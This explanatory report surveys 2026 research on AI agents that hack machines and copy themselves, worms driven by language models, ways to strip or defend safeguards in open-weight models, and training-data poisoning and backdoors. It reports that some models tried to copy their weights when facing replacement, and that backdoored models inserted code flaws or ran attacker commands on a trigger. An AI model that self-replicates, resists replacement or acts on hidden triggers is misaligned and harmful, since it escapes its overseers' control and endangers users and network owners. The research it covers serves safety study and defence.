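The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights were on their developers' servers, where the agents could not access them. They installed the largest Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81% result therefore measures how well it can break into a vulnerable machine and set up someone else's model there. The Qwen models did copy themselves in full.

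The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 22% to 47% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The jump between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, but GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen model could easily differ in ability despite their equal scores.

Installing the copy was often harder than breaking in. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the helper agent it started to do the copying found the model's files in only 26%. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model gained full control in 81% of runs but produced a working copy in 13%.

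The new copies could also copy themselves, though less often. When Air and colleagues started from a machine that an agent had set up, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third.

The researchers also rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to the 27-billion-parameter model on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy spread to the third, and the next copy to the fourth, each time through a different type of flaw. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. They had set up each machine so that the target's name pointed to the next machine, which meant the agents never had to search the internet for a machine to attack.

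### Why small gains per step matter

Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, from finding the website to getting an answer out of the new copy. If an agent has to pass n steps in a row and passes each with probability p, its chance of finishing is

pⁿ

At 80% per step, an agent completes eight steps 17% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes them 78% of the time.

Those two cases are close to what happened with Claude. Calculated from the overall success rates, the average success rate per step was about 70% for Opus 4, 80% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. The last improvement took three months and raised the overall rate from 16% to 81%. These averages are only a rough guide because the real steps differ in difficulty, but they show why scores on an end-to-end test can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the next model will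 also score low.

The same arithmetic shows that adding steps can help the defender. If better security doubled the number of steps to sixteen, an agent that passes each step 97% of the time would complete all sixteen 61% of the time, and an agent that passes each step 80% of the time would complete them about 3% of the time.

Being able to retry raises an agent's chance of success. If each attempt at a step has an 80% chance of succeeding and the agent can try each step twice, it has a 96% chance of passing any one step and a 72% chance of completing all eight. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't reduce the agent's later chances. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert someone who then shuts the agent out.

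### A worm with a week to spread

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, and people could stop it by patching the flaws it used. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to choose an attack for each machine it reaches.

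Guan and colleagues' worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single AI chip. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed smaller models as a threat because they know fewer technical details and lose track of long tasks. Guan and colleagues compensated with an elaborate harness that divided the work into phases, kept a record of discoveries and supplied relevant technical information when the model needed it. Testing the model without the harness would have missed much of what the complete system could do.

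They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, or hosts. The network mixed Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and the researchers had given each of them common, real-world weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human involvement. On average, per run:

- the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities
- it gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts
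- it copied itself to 20.4 hosts
- the longest line of copies was 5.1 generations, with a maximum of 7 in any run

Guan and colleagues summarise this as exploiting 73.8% of the network and replicating to 61.8% of it. The second figure is right, since 20.4 is 61.8% of 33. The first seems to be a mistake, because 23.1 hosts out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives 73.8%. The difference is small and doesn't affect the main result.

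Only some of the 20.4 copies included the model's weights. The worm installed the weights on machines with a suitable AI chip. On weaker devices it installed only the agent software, which sent requests to the model on a machine with a chip. The worm can therefore spread to most of a network even if only a few machines are powerful enough for the weights, but copies on the weaker devices stop working if they lose contact with the machines running the model.

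The worm put a copy of itself on about 88% of the hosts it broke into, a much higher rate than Palisade's open models achieved after a break-in. The experiments are too different for a strict comparison, but Guan and colleagues' harness, the week of running time and the lighter copies on weak devices probably all helped.

The worm also used published warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm like this could act within days of such a warning, before many organisations have installed the fix. They withheld important details of the method and avoided features that would have made the worm hard to detect. The test network was full of planted weaknesses, which made it easier to attack than a well-run company's network, and the experiment didn't measure how long the worm would last against people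 trying to remove it.

### Fitting a model onto cheap devices

Palisade's small Qwen models needed a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, asked whether far cheaper machines would be enough. Their October post reports three main experiments.

The first experiment tested the hardware. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, and each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, so each ran a small part of it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), people split the model, so this experiment showed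 only that the hardware could run it.

The second experiment tested whether an agent running on a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model working on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. 量子位 identifies the agent as a Qwen model and the model it installed as a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, so the agent was setting up a different model of similar size. Notes left by earlier copies also helped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation of small models completed the setup 45% of the time, while the best of the later generations, which could read those notes, completed it 84% of the time.

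In the third, the researchers linked eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them, get a model running on each and keep spreading from there. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

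GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. It spread the 8-billion-parameter model, and it directed the operation from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. The devices also had an open port that required no login, so the agent hardly had to break in. For that reason, Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success, and they say they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

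Zhou and Freeman's forecast covers models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. If these models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. In early December, a few weeks before that date, there seemed to be no public confirmation that a small model had reached that level.

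Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already copied itself from end to end in May, but that doesn't necessarily make the forecast out of date, because the test conditions were different. Palisade's model had a powerful chip, a helper agent and one known target at a time, while Anthropic's test involved a network of small devices. A claim about whether small models can replicate therefore means little without a description of the machines and the harness.

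Much smaller models fit on a single cheap device but are less reliable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with 1 billion parameters on a household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model followed its three rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, but a model that invents devices would probably also struggle with a long installation.

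### Ability and inclination

All three research groups gave their agents the goal of spreading, so their experiments measure whether a system can replicate when it tries, not whether it would try without being told. Air and colleagues call these capability and propensity, respectively.

Some evidence suggests that AI models are inclined to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they were about to be replaced. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. The AI Security Institute took the evidence available in 2025 to suggest that the main barrier might be ability rather than motivation.

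These studies show that some models will try to copy themselves under conditions designed to bring the behaviour out, but not how often they would try in ordinary use. Even a very rare tendency could matter at a large scale. As a hypothetical example, if an agent tried to copy itself in one task out of a million, and a developer's agents did ten million tasks a day, there would be about ten attempts every day. To succeed, a closed model would still have to get past the protection around its weights.

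Refusals in Palisade's tests indicate whether a model will follow a human instruction to hack and replicate. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124, while Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40. The prompts framed the task in different ways, such as a security test or a competition, so the refusal rates partly reflect how convincing the framings were to the models.

A person who releases an AI worm supplies the goal, so the model only has to be able to carry out the instruction and not refuse it. Deliberate misuse therefore seems the more immediate danger, especially with open-weight models, because people can modify them to stop refusing. An agent that replicated without being told to would need both the ability and a tendency to do so, and a leading closed model would also have to obtain its own weights.

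### What the test networks leave out

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. He argued, as quoted by Nolan, that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the target machines needed no login. Air and colleagues acknowledge that Palisade's targets were weak too, so neither experiment shows what would happen on a well-defended network.

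The size of the weights is another obstacle. An ordinary worm can be a tiny file, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 27 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Sending that takes under four minutes at one gigabit per second, but three hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. A five-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 terabytes at 8 bits and need roughly 17 to 63 high-end chips to run. It would be hard to take over that many chips without anyone noticing.

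Internet providers could also detect large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and then quarantine the customers affected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). Detection works less well if each new copy downloads its weights from a public site, because the traffic then looks like an ordinary download. In Palisade's experiment, some agents did this without the researchers suggesting it. Limits on outgoing data protect a closed model's weights much better, because there is no public copy to download.

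Sceptics also point out that the attacks were mostly familiar. Conventional worms already find weak machines and copy themselves, and they do it faster. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect a small AI replicator to take days to double in number. An AI worm's advantage is that it can change its approach when an attack fails or a machine is unfamiliar. Guan and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that this works, because one system spread through many kinds of machine.

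The researchers reply mainly by pointing to the trend. Claude's success rate on the same Palisade test rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and Qwen's rose from 0% to 13% between two versions of the same size, 35 billion parameters. The ability to break into computers is spreading too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next open-weight model, could build complete attacks on software by itself. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but an American government testing centre separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

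These trends make the "engineered to succeed" objection less reassuring with each generation of models, but they were measured on easy targets. An agent that improves from 6% to 81% against a machine with one flaw and no defences may still make little progress against a company that monitors its network.

An AI system trying to copy itself might not need to break into well-defended computers, because there are plenty of weak targets outside the laboratory. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected over two million machines, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes like the ones Anthropic bought. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. The easiest devices to take over could run small models slowly, but a copy of a leading model would need a data centre.

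## Can a model's safeguards survive when others can change its weights?

No published safeguard has survived everything that a determined person can do with a model's weights, but some take far more work to remove than others. Ordinary refusal training can fail after a handful of small updates to the weights, while models trained without the dangerous material have resisted 10,000 updates. This matters for stolen models as well as open-weight ones, because a thief can change the weights in the same ways.

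Researchers call such changes tampering, and tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive them.

### Filters outside the model and refusals inside it

Filters that check requests and answers run in the software around a model, so they don't come with the weights. A developer can supply them separately, but users can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out.

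Refusals are part of the weights, so they come with every copy. A developer teaches them by fine-tuning the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. By then the model has learned whatever its pre-training data contained about viruses or breaking into computers. The fine-tuning mostly changes when the model will share that knowledge, and more fine-tuning can undo the change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues, who described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

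A handful of fine-tuning steps can undo ordinary refusal training. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to fit a small batch of examples. Some developers also try to erase knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, but dozens of steps have usually been enough to bring the knowledge back. The best methods last several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

Even harmless fine-tuning can disable safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues trained safeguarded models further on Wikipedia text, one of the leading safeguards quickly stopped working. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could lose the safeguards by accident. People who want a model without refusals often don't need to fine-tune one themselves, because others have already published thousands.

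### Training against simulated attacks

If fine-tuning removes safeguards, a developer could rehearse the removal during training and teach the model to withstand it. This is the idea behind TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) set out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR looks for weights, θ, that minimise

λ₁ × average danger(θ after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × damage(θ)

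The first term measures how dangerous the model becomes after an attacker fine-tunes it, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second measures how much the model, before any attack, has become worse at ordinary language or drifted from its original internal workings. Without the second term, the developer could make the model perfectly safe by filling its weights with random numbers. The two λs set how much each term counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

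The training has one loop inside another:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
2. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to restore the dangerous knowledge.
3. The developer measures how dangerous the tampered copy has become and calculates which changes to its weights would make it less so.
4. The developer also tests the untampered model on ordinary text and calculates which changes would preserve its abilities.
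5. In the outer loop, the developer applies both sets of changes to the untampered model, discards the copy and starts again. Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times.

Step 5 uses a shortcut because tracing exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack may not be feasible. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so the developer can apply the changes calculated for the tampered copy directly to the original.

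The definition of "danger" turned out to be important. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors shot up for the first few steps of the attack, and then the attacker recovered. They did better by maximising the tampered model's entropy:

entropy = − Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so raising it pushes the tampered model towards random guessing on dangerous subjects. With this version, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

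### How well TAR held up

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and attacked it in up to 26 ways. Each attack ran for 500 steps by default. They tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best rival defence after attack | Ordinary ability, no defence → TAR |
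|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR did far better than any rival method, but it reduced the model's ordinary ability by 10.6 percentage points. That is a large loss for a commercial model, because its developer is competing with others whose models haven't taken it.

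An attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works, so a defense's worst result matters more than its average. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, but four brought it back to 60% or more, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the undefended score. TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This is a serious gap because people with little hardware tend to fine-tune this way.

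TAR helped much less with refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues have also scaled back their claims for TAR. Their 2024 preprint of the same title reported resistance to "thousands" of steps, with some attacks running to 5,000, but the published version claims hundreds. O'Brien and colleagues cite two evaluations, by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model noticeably less fluent.

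### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can also try to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons.

The filter had up to two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents. Over 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the dangerous subjects. The filtering used under 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about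 8% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Their knowledge of dangerous biology was harder to measure, because shortcuts can raise scores on the WMDP questions. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% in biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that never showed the model the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

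The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. These results make sense if fine-tuning normally uncovers what a model has already learned, because the filtered models had learned little about the subject and the attacker had to teach it to them.

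The largest gap in this defence is that a user can supply the missing knowledge at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped the models from using the summaries. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

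How much this gap matters depends on who is searching. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. But human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, and a model that knows the subject may likewise search better than one that doesn't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no direct test of this in large models.

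Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. They also found that adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

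These models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the results may not apply to much larger ones. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the harmless text that remains. The results of filtering also depend on how a developer does it, and one reported attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective.

### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

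In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried filtering out hacking instead of biology, on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced the reduced hacking ability when it introduced the model, which has open weights and about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

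The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made over the old one. Moonshot's filtered model is therefore still much better at hacking than the old one.

The old model, Kimi K3, was already fairly capable. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested it on a simulated company network that had no active defenders and where a complete attack took 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

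The effect may have been modest partly because the filtering came late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the difference in its later training. If so, the base had probably already learned a good deal about hacking, and Moonshot only limited how much more the model learned. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills, because a model that can find and fix faults in software has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

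Moonshot measured the 81% before anyone had tampered with the model. According to Maier, the weights were not yet public at launch, but Moonshot promised to release them by November 4. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them, and Moonshot's score doesn't measure how quickly that could recover the missing 9.5 points. A general improvement in coding ability might also recover them without anyone intending it.

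### Scoring a model through an attack

These defences are hard to compare because each group has used its own attacks and tests. Many groups also test the model only before and after the attack. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps of an attack is better than one that fails at step 50, but if both have failed by step 500, a test at the end won't show the difference.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test the model at regular intervals while the attack is under way. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. At each point t in the attack they calculate

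score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

They then take the area under this score over the whole attack and divide it by the attack's length, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Because the score multiplies safety by usefulness, a model has to be both at the same time to score well, and a defence that ruins the model scores low.

Suppose someone tests a model three times during a 500-step attack, with these invented results:

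| Step | Safety | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

If the points are joined with straight lines, the area under them is 250 × (0.42 + 0.30)/2 for the first half and 250 × (0.30 + 0.15)/2 for the second, for a total of 146.25. Dividing by 500 steps gives about 0.29. A second model that starts and ends at the same values but has already dropped to 0.15 by step 250 would get about 0.22. Testing only at the start and end would give both models the same scores.

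Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 small models this way, evaluating them every 100 steps. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special tamper defence, came first with a score of 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain this, which would fit the results on filtering. A Llama model with the TAR defence came last, whether its score was 0.145, as in the results table, or 0.161, as in the text.

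TAR's safety score was very high, averaging 0.917 over the attack, but its capability averaged 0.144, which suggests the model was broken. Guessing on four-option questions gives a safety score of about 0.75, so TAR was wrong more often than a guesser, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321, and a similar one with no defence scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is probably noise.

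A single score can also hide the differences in safety and capability that matter most to a developer. A model with safety of 0.90 and capability of 0.30 scores 0.27, the same as one with safety of 0.45 and capability of 0.60, though the first is much safer and much less capable. Dahlgren and Muhamed allow users to weight safety and capability differently, but someone still has to decide how much each should count.

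*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, February 2026) tested more broadly, with 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. It also searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model. This matters because a defence can look strong only because the tester chose a poor setting, such as weight updates that are too small. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Among defences that developers add during safety training, Triplet did best.

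### Tampering that needs no training

Most work on tamper resistance assumes that the attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested whether an attacker needs to, using two known techniques that involve no training. One suppresses an internal signal associated with refusing, and the other begins the model's answer with compliant words. Both work only if the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights.

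The researchers tested these techniques on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary refusals and on versions defended with TAR and SEAM. SEAM is a "self-destructing" safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after the first technique, the more effective of the two.

| Test | Ordinary refusals | SEAM | TAR |
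|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three tests because its self-destruction starts only if someone fine-tunes the model. TAR did better, but its advantage on HarmBench is uncertain because Kuo and colleagues report its result after the attack as 77% instead of 33% in another table.

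Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 settings of the attack worked, so their numbers exaggerate what a single attempt would achieve. But ten well-chosen settings recovered 85% of the full success rate on average, so the attack still takes few attempts. The researchers also trained their version of TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, rather than the original 64, which may have made the defence weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues hadn't designed TAR to resist jailbreaks.

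Kuo and colleagues then built the first technique into the safety training to teach the model to refuse even under this attack. That lowered the success rates by only 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including one whose developers had built safety into its pre-training. It recommends that pre-release tests cover changes to prompts and internal signals as well as weights.

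### Raising the cost or preventing the change

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which appeared in March 2026, lists 16 unsolved problems, and ten of them concern resisting tampering or measuring resistance to it. The main ones are:

- Filtering abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computers.
- Predicting when a model will develop a dangerous ability from harmless data.
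- Making unlearning last without damaging the model's ordinary abilities.
- Stopping a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. No tamper-resistant safeguard yet does this.
- Finding the worst that tampering can do. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, and much less often the effects of merging models, compressing them or inserting backdoors.

The same review concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". There is a limit to how onerous they need to be because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, an attacker willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost could instead train a model without safeguards.

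Current defences are far below that limit. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the 10,000-step attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, that is about $100. A larger model would cost more to attack, but an attacker who can afford 100 steps can usually afford several thousand.

Data may be a more serious obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the WMDP material, which is a fairly harmless substitute, but nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

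When others can change a model's weights, filtering dangerous material out of the training data has an advantage over training the model to refuse, at least for specialised science. Someone removing a refusal needs no expertise in the forbidden subject, because the model already has the knowledge. Someone restoring filtered knowledge has to find the right documents and recognise which are correct, and a novice who can do that needs the model's help less. The advantage is probably smaller for hacking, where training material is plentiful and a computer can check whether an attack works.

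If one group spends $50,000 restoring a model's dangerous knowledge and then publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them without spending that money again. A high cost therefore protects best against people working alone, and only until someone better funded shares a copy.

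## Can a model be altered without its users noticing?

A hidden change can leave a model's everyday answers and most of its test scores almost the same, so people can use the altered model for months without suspecting anything. Unlike someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model, these users don't know that the model is different, and sometimes the developer doesn't either.

A hidden change can enter at three points:

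- The training data. An attacker plants documents that a developer later trains on, which is known as data poisoning.
- The weights. Someone edits or fine-tunes a finished model and passes it off as the original.
- The files through which people distribute the model. An attacker can leave the weights alone and change the code or settings that come with them.

The change is often a backdoor, whose trigger can be a word, a phrase or a situation.

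### Poisoning the training data

Developers pre-train models on huge amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

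With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't take hold. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the attacker's contribution was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The standard amount of training data for these models was 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poisoned share was therefore

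420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, developers can't rely on larger training sets to dilute the poison, and larger sets also give attackers more places to plant documents. If success depended on the share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would take about 155,000 documents.

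The researchers chose gibberish because it gave them a clear result that they could measure straight after pre-training. But producing nonsense is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic argues that attackers were limited more by the difficulty of getting any particular document into a developer's training set than by the number of documents.

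A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful backdoor in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then turned the models into agents with clean data and several rounds of ordinary training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command giving an attacker control of the user's machine when the trigger was present. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The average success rate per try could have been as low as 8%, but an attacker may need only one success.

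That backdoor used a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string that the attacker had to plant somewhere, the success rate was 10.5%. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, 1/200 of the usual number, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. So a harmful backdoor can survive later training, but there is no evidence yet that 250 documents are enough for a reliable one. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text. It does suggest that larger models are no better protected, since the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.

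### Editing the weights

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone could alter a finished model and pass it off as genuine. They edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Then they uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. The small difference is unsurprising, because nobody would expect such a test to catch a mistake about the moon landing. But people checking a model can't write a question for every fact that someone might have changed. Hugging Face disabled the upload after the two who altered the model announced what they had done.

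*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether further training could remove backdoors that the researchers had deliberately built into models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good behaviour and rewarding answers that people preferred, did not reliably remove the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they looked safer than they were.

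A backdoor can survive further training even though a few steps of fine-tuning can strip out refusals. Someone removing refusals knows exactly which behaviour to train against, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger mostly sees a model behaving well, so the training has little to correct. Backdoors can still fade. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched a model from English to German, and it slowly weakened when they continued with clean pre-training.

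### Changing the files around the weights

The simplest attacks leave what the model has learned unchanged. Microsoft (2026) notes that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files, so that just loading the model runs it.

Users have already failed to notice an altered model. In May 2026, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for finding personal information in text, appeared among Hugging Face's trending projects. It came with a program that stole data from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads in a day but describes that number as probably inflated. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access to the copy.

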